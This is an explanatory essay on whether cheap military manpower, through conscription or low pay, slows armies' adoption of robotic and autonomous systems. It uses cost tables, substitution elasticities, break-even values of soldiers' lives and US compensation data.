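# Cheap Military Manpower and the Adoption of Autonomous Systems

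## What makes a soldier cheap, and what counts as automation

Armies can do many of their jobs with either people or machines, and the choice depends partly on what each costs. Suppose a platoon holds a position two kilometres beyond the last point a truck can safely reach, and needs water and ammunition every night. Soldiers can carry the load on their backs, or a ground robot (an uncrewed ground vehicle) can take it along the same track. The defence ministry has to find the money to buy the robot. The soldiers are already serving, and if the state pays them very little, sending them looks almost free.

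The claim is that armies with cheap soldiers buy machines later or not at all. *The economic case against conscription* (Newsroom, 2024), a commentary from New Zealand, argues conversely that a military that must pay enough to attract recruits may hire fewer and equip each one better. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (Arkin and Sukhatme, 2015) says autonomous systems are attractive to the US armed forces partly because they let one soldier do the work of many, which saves money and helps the government avoid a draft.

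The idea goes back to at least 1850, when the German economist Johann Heinrich von Thünen complained that armies would sacrifice a hundred young men to save one cannon. His passage appears alongside *Conscription*, an encyclopedia entry by Jehn, a former Pentagon personnel chief. Thünen reckoned that the hundred men represented at least twenty times as much capital as the gun. But the treasury had to pay for the gun, while the state could conscript the men.

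Low wages alone don't settle whether a state will automate. A state that saves on wages has more money left for machines, and it may want them for reasons unrelated to pay. "Cheap" is also ambiguous, because a soldier has several costs and different people bear them.

### Three costs of one soldier

The budget cost of a soldier is what the military spends on pay, upkeep, training, pensions and compensation. The opportunity cost is what society gives up by having that person serve, chiefly the work he or she would otherwise do. The political cost is the loss of votes, support for the war and perhaps the next year's recruits that a government suffers when soldiers die.

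Greece shows how far the budget cost of a conscript can differ from the opportunity cost. Until the end of 2025, an ordinary Greek conscript received €8.80 a month. From 1 January 2026, the newspaper To Vima reports, the basic rate is €50 inland and €100 in border regions. The minimum wage for a full-time civilian job has been €920 a month since April 2026, or €1,073.33 on a twelve-month basis, according to Mondaq's *Ministerial Decision 8934/2026 on the Statutory Minimum Salary and Daily Wage*. A conscript at an inland base therefore still receives less than 5 percent of the minimum wage on a twelve-month basis. Pay is only part of the budget cost, since the army also has to house, feed and train the conscript. The minimum wage is also only a rough measure of lost work, because a qualified electrician gives up more and an unemployed school-leaver less. The pay rise increased the budget cost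 of each conscript but did not change the value of the civilian work that Greece forgoes.

Economists have long accused defenders of the draft of confusing these two costs. Poutvaara and Wagener (2007), in *Conscription*, define the true cost of drafting someone as the pay at which that person would have volunteered, which covers both the lost production and the unpleasantness of serving. In Jehn's example, if it would take $15,000 a year to attract enough volunteers and the state instead drafts people at $7,000, each draftee in effect pays an $8,000 tax in labour. Poutvaara and Wagener cite an estimate that the old Belgian draft cost society twice what it cost the budget.

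Conscription can cost an economy more than hiring the same labour at market pay. ifo Institute's *Economic Costs of Reintroducing Conscription or a Compulsory Social Year* (2024) modelled a one-year, low-paid draft of 5 percent of each age cohort in Germany. It put the loss of private consumption at €4 billion, compared with €3 billion for hiring the same amount of labour at market pay. The conscripts' own consumption fell by 2.7 percent, while everyone else's hardly changed. The results depend on the model's assumptions about careers and taxes, but they show how a draft can have a large cost that most voters hardly notice.

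"Cheap" has to mean cheap to whoever decides, because the choice of how to make the supply run depends on which of these costs reach that person. A company commander who has thirty conscripts on hand pays nothing extra to send six of them up the track. A finance ministry sees the cost of their pay and upkeep. Nobody in the chain may see the opportunity cost, because the conscripts and their families bear it. Poutvaara and Wagener think commanders who regard draftees as cheap labour will be tempted to use too much labour and too little capital, and they read the overstaffed units and tedious routines of conscript armies as signs of this.

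The political damage from a soldier's death need not depend on the soldier's pay. In *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties*, Horowitz, Simpson and Stam (2011) draw on the theory of property seizure to argue that a state tends to waste what it takes without paying the market price, and so will be careless with conscripts' lives. They quote Paul Wolfowitz, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2003 that the Pentagon could no longer treat manpower as "abundant and cheap" once it had to recruit volunteers. They attribute the opposing argument to the political scientist Joseph Vasquez, who holds that a draft reaches families with influence and so makes leaders fear casualties more. If Vasquez is right, the soldiers who are cheapest to keep can also be the most politically damaging to lose, and a government might use a robot to carry loads even though conscripts could carry them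 for almost nothing.

How much a soldier's death matters to a politician seeking votes also depends on who dies. During the Vietnam War, US draft boards could defer some men and take others until a lottery replaced that system in late 1969. Atkinson et al. found that under the selective draft, deaths were 32 percent higher in counties with uncompetitive elections than in counties with close ones.

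### Conscripts, volunteers and mixed forces

Conscription, or the draft, is compulsory military service, usually for less than the person could earn elsewhere. A volunteer force has to attract soldiers with pay and conditions. Governments can also combine the two, as Poutvaara and Wagener note in a separate paper, and the mixtures vary widely. In Denmark, according to *Drafting restraint* (Margulies, 2024), each intake of conscripts used to enlarge an army of about 8,400 by half, yet only 6.5 percent of the men in an age group had to serve. In the United States, draftees made up about a fifth of the more than 11 million people who served between August 1964 and March 1973.

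The cost of a soldier varies within a mixed force, where a conscript may cost a small fraction of what a career sergeant does. The draft can also hold down the pay of volunteers because, as Jehn points out, a state that can compel people to serve has less need to offer higher wages.

Whether soldiers are conscripts or volunteers doesn't by itself determine how cheap they are. A volunteer costs roughly what it takes to outbid the alternatives, which may not be much where civilian jobs are scarce or badly paid. Conscription can also slow automation for a reason other than price. Conscripts often leave soon after they have learned the job, and Poutvaara and Wagener argue that teaching a complicated system to someone who will be gone within the year may not be worth the time. An army could then do without the robot because it has nobody to run it, even if it wants to replace the carrying party.

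### Mechanisation, remote control and autonomy

Machines replace people in different ways. Mechanisation gives a person a more powerful tool. If engineers improve the track so that a truck can use it, one driver does the work of the whole carrying party, but the driver is still in danger. A remote-controlled system moves the person somewhere else. With a bomb disposal robot, for example, a technician usually steers the machine from a distance to inspect a device or place an explosive charge next to it. An autonomous system carries out some or all of a task without a person steering it.

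Mechanisation mainly saves labour. Remote control mainly saves lives, and may save no labour at all if each robot needs its own operator as well as people to repair it and charge its batteries. Autonomy can save both. Arkin and Sukhatme suggest that more autonomy could let a single bomb disposal technician run several vehicles at once. A low wage bill ought therefore to weaken the case for autonomy more than the case for remote control. It might even favour remote control, since operators would also be cheap.

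The borders are blurry in practice. The Australian Army uses a scale with four levels, which Wyatt, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding How to Scale and Accelerate the Adoption of Robotic and Autonomous*, describe:

- remotely operated, where a person steers;
- automatic, where a person stays in the loop to monitor and can step in;
- autonomic, where a person supervises the system or gives it tasks;
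- autonomous, where a person starts the process and the system then acts independently.

Wyatt and colleagues complain that people often confuse the bottom of this scale with the top. Much of what the press calls autonomous is a machine that a person is operating.

States have not agreed on an international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. The Pentagon's directive, which had last been revised in January 2023 when the service wrote, covers weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". This definition depends on the operator's role, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. It may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within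 90 days and a review every year after that. An unarmed robot that finds its own way along the track on the supply run falls outside the current definition because it selects no targets. For questions about manpower, it makes more sense to ask how many people each task still needs.

Buying a few machines is also different from using them at scale. In July 2003 the Australian Army sent four small Aerosonde surveillance drones to Solomon Islands. The detachment came home the following March and the army did not replace it. Wyatt and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the unit lacked the people or aircraft for a second rotation and that the army did not own the drones. By the early 2020s every Australian infantry and cavalry battalion had some drones of its own. Both episodes count as adoption in a loose sense, but wages are likely to matter much more in the later one.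 An army can pay for four machines out of an experimental budget without asking whether they are cheaper than soldiers, but that question is harder to avoid when it is equipping every battalion.

### Other reasons to buy the machine, or not to

If one country has expensive soldiers and many robots, and its neighbour has cheap soldiers and few robots, the price of soldiers is one of several possible explanations for the difference.

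Threat is the most awkward of them because it can affect both the supply of cheap soldiers and the demand for machines. *Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) found that states with territorial disputes or terrorism problems are more likely to seek drones. *Determinants of Military Conscription* (Asal, Conrad and Toronto, 2016) found that states at war or in a rivalry with another state are more likely to draft soldiers. A threatened country may therefore have both cheap soldiers and many machines, which could hide a real effect of cheap soldiers on automation.

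Differences in wealth have the opposite effect, because they would produce the claimed pattern even if no army had ever compared a soldier with a machine. Rich countries have high wages, which make soldiers expensive, and they also have the money for robots. Poor countries may draft soldiers because they struggle to collect taxes, a motive Poutvaara and Wagener mention, and they would have trouble paying for robots whatever their soldiers cost.

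Adoption also depends on whether a country has the industrial capacity to build or maintain a system, or can find a seller. Fuhrmann and Horowitz report that technological capacity strongly predicts which countries obtain the most sophisticated drones. Foreign supply can quickly change which countries have access. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone*, link the spread of armed drones among non-democracies after 2010 to China's entry into the export market. They also find that states seeking status are more likely to pursue armed drones, a motive that a cost comparison would miss.

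Aversion to casualties and military habit have both strongly influenced US adoption of uncrewed systems. Rhodes, in *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, reviews the 2025 book of the same name by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia MacDonald, who trace US investment in these systems partly to a belief, formed by Vietnam, that they would reduce losses and so preserve public support for military operations. The United States ended its draft in 1973, at the close of the same war, so it is hard to separate the effect of fearing casualties from that of the new cost of volunteers. Military habit mostly slows adoption. The book, as Rhodes summarises it, treats the culture of each armed service as a greater barrier than arguments about capability. Wyatt and colleagues describe an Australian case in which the air force trained people for an armed drone that it never bought, while it advocated for fighter aircraft.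 A labour shortage is evidently not enough to ensure automation. Wyatt and colleagues also looked at the building trade, which has dangerous work and too few skilled workers but adopts robots slowly because of the upfront cost and because few people in the industry know how to use them.

Finally, some machines do things that people cannot do at any wage. Rhodes makes this point about the Predator, an American surveillance drone that stayed in the air for longer than crewed aircraft could sustain over long periods. Cheap pilots would not have changed that. The claim about cheap soldiers therefore applies only to jobs like the supply run, where people are a real alternative to machines.

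### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use economic theory to predict whether a change in the price of soldiers should lead an army to automate more or less, given assumptions about how easily machines replace people. They can't use it to determine how large the effect is in any real army, or whether generals respond to prices at all. Military cost accounts provide some of the missing numbers and can show whether a robot or a carrying party costs the defence budget less. But the accounts usually leave out the opportunity cost, and evidence of a saving doesn't prove that anyone acted on it.

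Cross-country statistics can test whether countries with cheap soldiers also have few machines, and can adjust for wealth or threat where data exist, but the adjustment is never complete. Horowitz and colleagues point out that very large wars push states from volunteers to conscripts, so war and recruitment affect each other. Margulies, who studies whether drafts restrain leaders from starting conflicts, calls this kind of shared cause the main obstacle to testing the question. The measures are also crude. A yes-or-no variable for conscription treats Denmark the same as a country that drafts nearly everyone, and equipment spending per soldier doesn't distinguish tanks from robots.

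Changes in the draft allow a closer comparison, since the country is the same before and after. But governments do not end conscription at random. Poutvaara and Wagener suggest that several European states dropped it in the 1990s because they felt less threatened, and a state that feels safer may also change what equipment it buys. Historical cases can reveal motives when officers wrote down why they wanted or rejected a machine. Their weakness is selection bias. Wyatt and colleagues observe that studies of military innovation usually look backwards and at a single actor.

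The war in Ukraine provides evidence on robots in heavy use, but the pay of soldiers, the danger they face and the supply of machines have all changed there at the same time. Comparing countries that are short of recruits with countries that have plenty adds variety, but there are few cases and they differ in many ways. Simulations and forecasts about AI are the only evidence on machines that do not exist yet. Modellers can use them to work out what would follow if robots became cheaper or needed fewer operators, but they have to assume whether armies would then buy the robots.

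## How economic theory links the price of soldiers to the choice of machines

Economists model an army much as they model a factory. The army combines soldiers and equipment to produce a military result, and several combinations can usually produce the same result. An army that wants the result at the lowest cost will use fewer machines per soldier when soldiers are cheap. How many fewer depends on how easily machines can do the soldiers' work. An army with few machines per soldier can still have many machines if it has enough soldiers.

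### The least-cost mix

A hypothetical battalion has to move the same tonnage to its forward positions every night. Sixty soldiers could do it without robots. Four robots on the easiest tracks would free twenty of them, or five soldiers per robot. Four more robots, on rougher ground, would free another twelve soldiers, the next four would free eight, and the four after that would free only four. Economists call the curve through these combinations of soldiers and robots an isoquant, because output is the same everywhere along it.

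A budget line joins all the combinations of soldiers and robots that cost the same amount. If a soldier costs the army $2,000 a month and a robot $5,000, one robot costs as much as 2.5 soldiers. Adding robots saves money as long as each new one frees more than 2.5 soldiers, so the battalion should stop at eight. On a graph, this is where the lowest budget line that reaches the isoquant touches it.

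| Soldiers | Robots | Monthly cost, soldier at $500 | Soldier at $2,000 | Soldier at $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $240,000 |
| 40 | 4 | $40,000 | $100,000 | $180,000 |
| 28 | 8 | $54,000 | $96,000 | $152,000 |
| 20 | 12 | $70,000 | $100,000 | $140,000 |
| 16 | 16 | $88,000 | $112,000 | $144,000 |

When a soldier costs $500, a robot costs as much as ten soldiers and the battalion should buy none, but when a soldier costs $4,000, it should buy twelve. Only the relative price matters. If soldiers still cost $500 but robots fell to $1,250 a month, the battalion would again want eight robots, so a low enough robot price can cancel out the effect of cheap soldiers.

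### How far the mix moves

Real armies have far more than five options, so economists usually replace the table with a formula. A common choice assumes that the elasticity of substitution, written σ, is the same at every point on the isoquant. If S is the number of soldiers, M the amount of equipment and X the military result, then

X = [a·M^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·S^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much equipment contributes. Let w be the cost of a soldier and r the cost of a unit of equipment. At the least-cost mix, the last dollar spent on soldiers adds as much to the result as the last dollar spent on equipment. That condition gives

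M/S = k × (w/r)^σ

where k is a constant. The ratio of equipment to soldiers therefore varies with the relative wage raised to the power σ. If the relative wage rises fourfold and σ is 1.2, which is close to one estimate from historical military data, the ratio rises about 5.3 times. If σ is 0.5, it only doubles.

Multiplying both sides by r/w gives the ratio of spending on equipment to spending on soldiers, which varies with (w/r)^(σ−1). When soldiers become more expensive, equipment's share of spending therefore rises only if σ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, the army still has more equipment per soldier, but it spends so much more on each soldier that equipment's share falls.

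With a fixed budget, this also determines whether the army ends up with more machines in total. The next table shows how a fourfold rise in the cost of soldiers affects an army that starts by splitting its budget equally between soldiers and equipment, if the price of equipment doesn't change.

| Elasticity of substitution | Equipment per soldier | Equipment's share of budget | Total equipment | Total soldiers |
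|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 33% | down 33% | down 67% |
| 1 | 4 times | 50% | unchanged | down 75% |
| 1.2 | 5.3 times | 57% | up 14% | down 78% |

The row for 0.5 is relevant to an old dispute about the American draft. *Economics and the All-Volunteer Force* (Warner, Miller and Asch, 2007) reports that some critics of a volunteer force feared its higher pay bill would crowd out military research and hardware. With a fixed budget, they would have been right if soldiers and equipment were poor substitutes. An army with cheap soldiers could then own more machines in total, but fewer per soldier, than an otherwise identical army with expensive soldiers.

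The economist Gary Becker thought soldiers and hardware were good substitutes. In a 1957 paper for RAND, a research institute funded mostly by the US Air Force, he argued that if the military had to pay the full price of men, it would want fewer of them, partly because it would use more hardware. If the two were perfect substitutes, he reasoned, the cost of a given amount of military output wouldn't rise at all, because the military could switch to hardware. RAND turned the paper down, and the Hoover Institution published it about fifty years later. Becker's evidence was thin. For example, he noted that the Chinese army had more men relative to hardware than the American one, but China's poverty could explain that just as well.

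Poutvaara and Wagener cite better evidence from the economist Thomas Straubhaar, who found that personnel costs take a significantly higher share of total spending in conscript armies than in professional ones, even though conscripts are underpaid. If the two kinds of army were otherwise alike, this would imply an elasticity above 1. But they differ in many other ways, including how rich their countries are and how many reservists those countries want to train.

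The elasticity also depends on how long the army has to adjust. Warner and colleagues point out that an army tends to use its existing equipment with a fixed number of people. A tank designed for a crew of four needs four people whatever they earn. The army can change the ratio of people to equipment when it orders the next tank. A rise in soldiers' pay might therefore have almost no effect on equipment for several years and a large one over several decades.

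### How a draft hides part of the price

A draft distorts this choice, because the army can pay a conscript less than his opportunity cost. Suppose each soldier in the battalion would otherwise do civilian work worth $2,000 a month, but the army drafts him and pays him $500. The battalion then uses 60 soldiers and no robots, for $30,000 a month. Buying eight robots and keeping only 28 soldiers would cost the army $24,000 more. But the 32 released soldiers would together gain $48,000 by returning to civilian work, so the country would be $24,000 better off each month.

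American economists worked out this argument in the 1960s, during the debate over the Vietnam draft. Walter Oi, who had studied the feasibility of a volunteer force while at the Defense Department, measured the hidden cost as the extra pay that draftees and reluctant volunteers would have needed to join willingly. He included reluctant volunteers because some men enlisted only to avoid being drafted. Econlib (2014) reports his estimate as $826 million to $1.134 billion in mid-1960s dollars, or $6.1 billion to $8.4 billion in 2013 dollars. Milton Friedman called the burden an "implicit tax" (Singleton 2014, *Slaves or Mercenaries*). He also compared the draft to the Great Pyramid, which would count as a cheap project if one ignored what the slaves lost by building it (quoted in the Adam Smith Institute's *Why conscription means higher taxes*).

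In *The Dynamic Cost of the Draft*, Lau, Poutvaara and Wagener trace the economic case against conscription to several authors, beginning with Hansen and Weisbrod's *Economics of the Military Draft* (1967). They also cite an estimate that the average German conscript in 1993 lost net income worth 2.4 times his service pay by serving, so his civilian income would have been 3.4 times that pay. If pay were the army's only cost, the formula above implies that a German army paying the civilian rate would use 4.3 times as much equipment per soldier at an elasticity of 1.2, and 1.8 times as much at 0.5. The true effect would be smaller, because the army also fed, housed and trained its conscripts, and it paid its career soldiers in full.

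Some of the loss appears only years later. Lau and colleagues model people who spend their first working year in service instead of studying or learning a trade, and find that more than a decade later they are still less productive than people of the same age who didn't serve. Poutvaara and Wagener estimate that drafting everyone for a year lowers annual output by up to 1 percent in the long run.

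Two complications reduce the number of machines that the country would be better off buying. Governments pay for robots out of taxes, which discourage work and investment. Warner and colleagues put the damage at 30 to 40 cents for each dollar raised. At 35 cents, collecting the extra $24,000 for the battalion's robots would cost the economy another $8,400, so the gain from buying them would fall from $24,000 to $15,600. The draft also does damage, though, because people emigrate, enrol in courses or marry to escape it.

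A volunteer army can also make soldiers look more expensive than they are. Economists advising the US government around 1970 estimated that a 10 percent rise in military pay would bring in 12.5 percent more recruits. Suppose an army has 1,000 recruits at $20,000 each and wants ten more. It has to raise pay by about 0.8 percent, and if everyone gets the rise, the ten cost it roughly $36,000 each. Almost half of that is extra pay for people who would have joined anyway, which is a cost to the army but not to society. If the army compares robots with soldiers at $36,000, it will buy too many robots. It could avoid this by paying signing bonuses only to people who need persuading, if it can tell who they are.

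After a draft ends, an army may also need fewer soldiers for reasons unrelated to machines. Oi observed, in a passage quoted in Reason magazine, that a draft makes the military take more men from each age group because draftees leave so soon. The presidential commission that recommended ending the US draft in 1970 estimated that having fewer people in training would by itself allow a 6 percent smaller force with no loss of readiness. Becker expected volunteers to try harder as well. Equipment per soldier could therefore rise even if the army bought no additional machines.

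### When the army can't get another soldier

This assumes that the army can have as many soldiers as it wants at the going price, which was roughly true under the American draft. Becker noted that the military drafted fewer than 150,000 men a year while about 1.3 million turned 20, and Friedman, in *Why Not a Volunteer Army?*, expected at most about a third of young men to have served by age 26. A commentary from FEE, an American free-market foundation, argues that the services had virtually no incentive to economise on men when every draftee earned $115 a month and the draft guaranteed an ample supply.

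Low pay lets an army use soldiers wastefully only when the supply of them is ample. If the law caps the number of conscripts and the battalion's share is 28, still at $500 a month, the battalion needs eight robots, even though sending sixty soldiers would be cheapest.

With twelve more soldiers, the battalion could do without four of those robots and save $20,000 a month, so each extra soldier would be worth about $1,670 a month. If it lost eight soldiers, it would need four more robots, which would cost $2,500 a month for each soldier lost. An army in this position should therefore treat a soldier as costing between $1,670 and $2,500 a month, whatever it pays. Economists call the difference between this value and the pay a shadow price, λ, and in the least-cost rule the army replaces w with w + λ.

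If the government tripled the conscripts' pay to $1,500, the battalion would still want eight robots. Researchers who compared its purchases before and after the rise would find that pay had no effect. They might wrongly conclude that the army ignored costs, because the pay figures wouldn't show the shortage it was responding to. A smaller intake of conscripts would lead the battalion to buy more robots even if pay stayed the same.

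It is hard to judge from theory how often the cap on conscripts matters. Poutvaara and Wagener say that an age group usually has more people than the military needs. A government in that position can raise the cap, as Denmark could when it was drafting only a small share of its young men, but it may choose not to because voters dislike the draft or the army lacks barracks and instructors. A shortage also affects the choice between soldiers and machines only if the person choosing knows about it, and a company commander with conscripts on hand may not notice that another unit badly needs them.

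### The price of risk on a supply run

The battalion's table leaves out the danger to the soldiers, and on a supply run near the front the danger may matter much more than pay. Suppose a robot costs $15,000 and lasts for 20 runs before the enemy destroys it or it wears out. That comes to $750 a run. Repairs and the radio link add $100, and the crew who operate it from a distance add $150, for a total of $1,000. A soldier who can carry the same load costs $50 a run but has a 1 percent chance of dying each time. (All of these figures are invented, and the example ignores wounds.)

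On pay alone, the soldier is twenty times cheaper. To include the risk, let V be the cost that the state attaches to a soldier's death. The soldier's run then costs $50 + 0.01V. It costs the same as the robot's run when V is

($1,000 − $50) / 0.01 = $95,000

At the break-even value of a soldier's death, sending the soldier costs the state as much as sending the robot. Two states with the same pay, robot and enemy can therefore choose differently if they value a death differently. A state that counts a death at $50,000 would put the cost of the soldier's run at $550 and send the soldier, while one that counts it at $200,000 would put the cost at $2,050 and send the robot.

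Pay has little effect on the result. If the soldier cost four times as much, at $200 a run, the break-even value would fall only from $95,000 to $80,000. If the risk of death doubled to 2 percent, the break-even value would fall to $47,500, and even the state that values a soldier's life at $50,000 would send the robot. The robot's survival matters just as much. If it lasted only 10 runs, each run would cost $1,750 and the break-even value would rise to $170,000.

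The size of the load matters most. If the robot carried as much as six soldiers, it would replace $300 of labour and six separate risks of death, and the break-even value would be less than $12,000. Even a state nearly indifferent to its soldiers' lives might then buy the robot.

The items counted in V depend on who is choosing. A finance ministry might count compensation to the family and the cost of training a replacement. A government worried about the next election would add the political damage. Thünen, the economist who complained that armies sacrificed men to save cannon, wanted to count all the money spent on a soldier's education and everything he would have earned in the rest of his life.

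Economists have also tried to infer the value of a life from what people do to avoid danger. Rohlfs (2012), in *The Economic Cost of Conscription and an Upper Bound on the Value*, uses two ways in which men responded to the Vietnam draft to estimate an upper limit on the value of a statistical life, the sum a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. That estimate reflects what men will give up for their own safety, but a state can draft them and send them into danger while valuing their lives at much less.

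Low pay doesn't have to mean a low V. If Joseph Vasquez is right that a draft makes leaders fear casualties more, a state may pay its conscripts almost nothing and still count each death as a loss of far more than $95,000. It would then buy robots for the dangerous jobs and give conscripts safer ones, such as kitchen work.

### When expensive labour leads to new machines

So far the battalion has been choosing among robots that already exist. Expensive soldiers might also lead people to invent better robots, an idea economists call induced innovation. John Hicks wrote in 1932 that a change in the relative prices of labour and capital is "itself a spur to invention", especially to inventions that use less of whatever has become more expensive.

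Economic historians have used the idea to explain why some countries mechanised before others. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, summarises the best-known cases. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that American industry advanced faster than British industry in the nineteenth century because labour was scarcer in the United States. Robert Allen attributed the Industrial Revolution largely to high British wages. The spinning jenny and two other cotton machines spread quickly in Britain but slowly in France and India, where, according to Allen, wages were too low for the machines to save much money. Warner and colleagues similarly argue that the higher cost of junior soldiers after the US draft ended encouraged firms and the services to develop equipment that needs fewer operators and is easier to repair.

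Acemoglu objects that scarce labour can also discourage invention. If workers are few, fewer people will use a new tool, and high wages leave firms with less profit to invest in one. The net effect depends on how the technology changes the amount that one more worker would add to output. Acemoglu calls a technology "strongly labor saving" if improving it reduces that amount, and "strongly labor complementary" if improving it increases that amount. Scarce labour encourages advances in the first kind and discourages advances in the second.

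Some military technologies replace soldiers, and others make them more useful. A better cargo robot makes an additional porter less useful, so a shortage of porters gives engineers more reason to improve the robot. A better night sight makes each infantryman more useful, but an army with fewer infantrymen needs fewer sights, so the manufacturer has less reason to improve them. An army short of soldiers may therefore get better robots and worse sights than it would have otherwise.

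The mathematical condition can be very demanding. Suppose an invention makes every existing machine more productive, in a model with the constant-elasticity formula from above and some third input, such as land, that the army can't increase. Let γ be the percentage by which output rises when soldiers and equipment both increase by 1 percent. Acemoglu shows that the invention is strongly labour saving only if

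1 − γ > 1/σ

With an elasticity of 1.2, γ would have to be below about 0.17, which means that doubling both soldiers and machines would raise output by no more than about 12 percent. That seems implausible for most military work. An elasticity slightly above 1 is thus enough to make an army buy more of the existing machines when soldiers get expensive, but probably not enough to encourage inventions of this type.

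Inventions that shift whole tasks from people to machines are much more likely to meet the condition. In one of Acemoglu's numerical examples, where technology shifts tasks from labour to capital, a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5. The variable measuring this shift rises from 0.75 to 0.80, and employment falls by almost half. A robot that takes over supply runs fits this description better than a faster truck, so the case for induced innovation is stronger for autonomous systems than for military equipment in general.

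Even then, a firm that designs a robot for an army of expensive volunteers can sell it to an army of cheap conscripts in another country. The second army still has to choose between soldiers and robots, but the robots available to it are now better or cheaper. Induced innovation may therefore explain where robots first appear, but not who owns them twenty years later.

### Armies are not firms

A firm that uses too many workers loses money, and a competitor may drive it out of business. An army has no such competitor in peacetime and sells nothing, so nobody can easily tell whether it is producing defence at the lowest cost. Its officers may also have goals other than keeping costs down. Becker recalled that US Air Force leaders liked the draft in the 1950s even though they took no draftees. Many able young men joined the Air Force to avoid the Army, and these recruits bore the hidden cost.

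Military pay is often a poor guide to scarcity as well. Warner and colleagues report that the US military still used a common pay table in the mid-1980s, with few extra payments for particular skills. Two presidential commissions had recommended major changes in the 1970s, but little came of them, partly because the uniformed military resisted. A planner who took the cost of a radar technician from that table would have thought technicians were about as plentiful as riflemen of the same rank.

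Prices may still have an effect. Warner and colleagues argue that once the United States had to pay its soldiers properly, officials had to consider the cost of manpower more explicitly. That might be enough to change what a ministry orders over ten or twenty years, even if company commanders never think in the model's terms. But it makes the model more useful for predicting the direction of change than its size.

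Skill is a bigger problem for the claim about cheap soldiers, because the simple model has only one kind of soldier. A robot usually replaces people with little training and needs others with a lot, such as technicians, whom a state can easily lack even when it has plenty of conscripts. Warner and colleagues describe a long trend in military technology towards less need for raw combat power and a higher premium for skill. Acemoglu notes that new technology can save one kind of labour and complement another, in which case a general shortage of people has no clear effect on invention.

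Short service makes trained technicians more expensive. Suppose it takes six months and $36,000 to train someone to maintain the robots. A conscript who serves for one year is useful for the remaining six months, so his training costs $6,000 per useful month. For an American draftee of the Vietnam era, who served for two years, the cost would be $2,000. For the average American volunteer in 2007, who served for about four and a half years, it would be $750. The volunteer has the highest pay of the three but might well be the cheapest technician. If a shortage of technicians raised the crew's cost on the supply run from $150 to $600, the robot's run would cost $1,450 and the break-even value would rise from $95,000 to $140,000, even though the pay of the soldiers who carry the loads had not changed.

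## What soldiers and machines cost in military accounts

Real prices are harder to find than the battalion's invented ones, because a planner first has to decide what to count. The cost of a soldier should include pay, food and housing, health care, recruitment and training spread over the months of useful service, pensions, and compensation for injury or death. Some of these items vary widely between countries. Russia has relied on large signing bonuses since 2022, for example, and pensions take a big share of India's defence budget. The cost of a machine should include the purchase price, expected losses, spare parts, repairs, the communications link, and the people who operate and maintain it. Expensive labour therefore raises the cost of the machine too, though usually by less than it raises the cost of the soldier.

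### Four prices for one American soldier

The Department of War's *Military Composite Standard Pay and Reimbursement Rates*, which took effect on 1 October 2026, put the average basic pay of an Army specialist or corporal (pay grade E-4) at $42,110 a year. Housing and food allowances, special pay, moving costs and money set aside for retirement bring the cost to $91,408. Current health care for soldiers and their families adds $14,677, which the department charges to other federal agencies and foreign governments that hire its personnel.

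Soldiers may also claim benefits after they leave. *Accrual Accounting for Veterans' Benefits* (Woodward 2026), a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) working paper, estimates that future disability and health benefits would cost about $90,000 a year per active-duty member if the government set the money aside in advance. That brings the total to roughly $196,000, more than four times basic pay.

The table applies these figures to the supply run from the previous section, where the robot cost $1,000 a run and a soldier had a 1 percent chance of dying. It assumes the soldier can work 200 nights a year.

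| What the planner counts | Cost per year | Cost per run | Break-even value of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic pay | $42,110 | $211 | $79,000 |
| Plus allowances, retirement and moves | $91,408 | $457 | $54,000 |
| Plus current health care | $106,085 | $530 | $47,000 |
| Plus future veterans' benefits | about $196,000 | $980 | $2,000 |

In the last row, the robot costs about the same as the soldier even before considering the danger. The robot's crew would also cost more at American rates, so the real break-even value would be higher. Even so, the choice of row matters a great deal.

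Even the last row leaves out recruitment and training. The department warns that its $91,408 rate is not the "fully-burdened cost" and should not guide decisions about workforce mix, which would include choosing between soldiers and robots. The $90,000 for veterans' benefits is an average over everyone on active duty, and it depends on how many eventually make claims. According to CBO's *Military Compensation* (2023), people who served after the attacks of September 2001 claim more often and for more conditions than earlier veterans did, whether or not they saw combat.

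Veterans' benefits also come out of another department's budget. The 2024 budget request included $551 billion for military compensation, of which $321 billion was for the Department of Veterans Affairs. A Pentagon official who compares a soldier with a robot can therefore ignore much of what the soldier costs the government. Future taxpayers will pay that part, much as conscripts bear the hidden cost of a draft.

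A Greek conscript at an inland base, at the other extreme, now receives €50 a month, or €600 over a full year. That excludes his food, bed, uniform, training and medical care, and the civilian work he gives up. If everything the army provides costs it €10,000 a year, the pay rise of January 2026, which multiplied his pay by almost six, would have raised the army's total cost for him by only about 5 percent. A researcher who compares conscripts' pay across countries may therefore be measuring something that hardly affects what the army spends.

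### What the Pentagon did when pay rose

After inflation, the Pentagon's compensation cost per service member was 184 percent higher in the 2024 budget request than in 1973, when the draft ended. CBO found that most of the growth came between 1999 and 2011, when the cost rose by 70 percent. It would have risen by 29 percent if it had kept pace with the compensation of the Pentagon's civilian staff. Another CBO estimate, cited in the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, puts compensation per member in the 2026 budget at 4.1 times its level in 1970, when the United States was still drafting men. Both estimates are averages that include career officers, so they don't isolate the cost of a draftee.

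Cancian (2015) calculates in *The Impact of Rising Compensation Costs on Force Structure* that $130 billion paid for 1.61 million active-duty troops and about a million reservists in 1994. Twenty years later, $137 billion in the same dollars paid for 450,000 fewer people. The military responded largely by finding cheaper people. Reservists, who cost between 22 and 32 percent as much per head as full-time troops, grew from 26 percent of the force before the Vietnam War to 39 percent in 2015. The Pentagon also hired contractors for jobs such as cooking and base maintenance. In 2007, at the height of the Iraq War, the United States had 165,000 troops there and about as many contractors.

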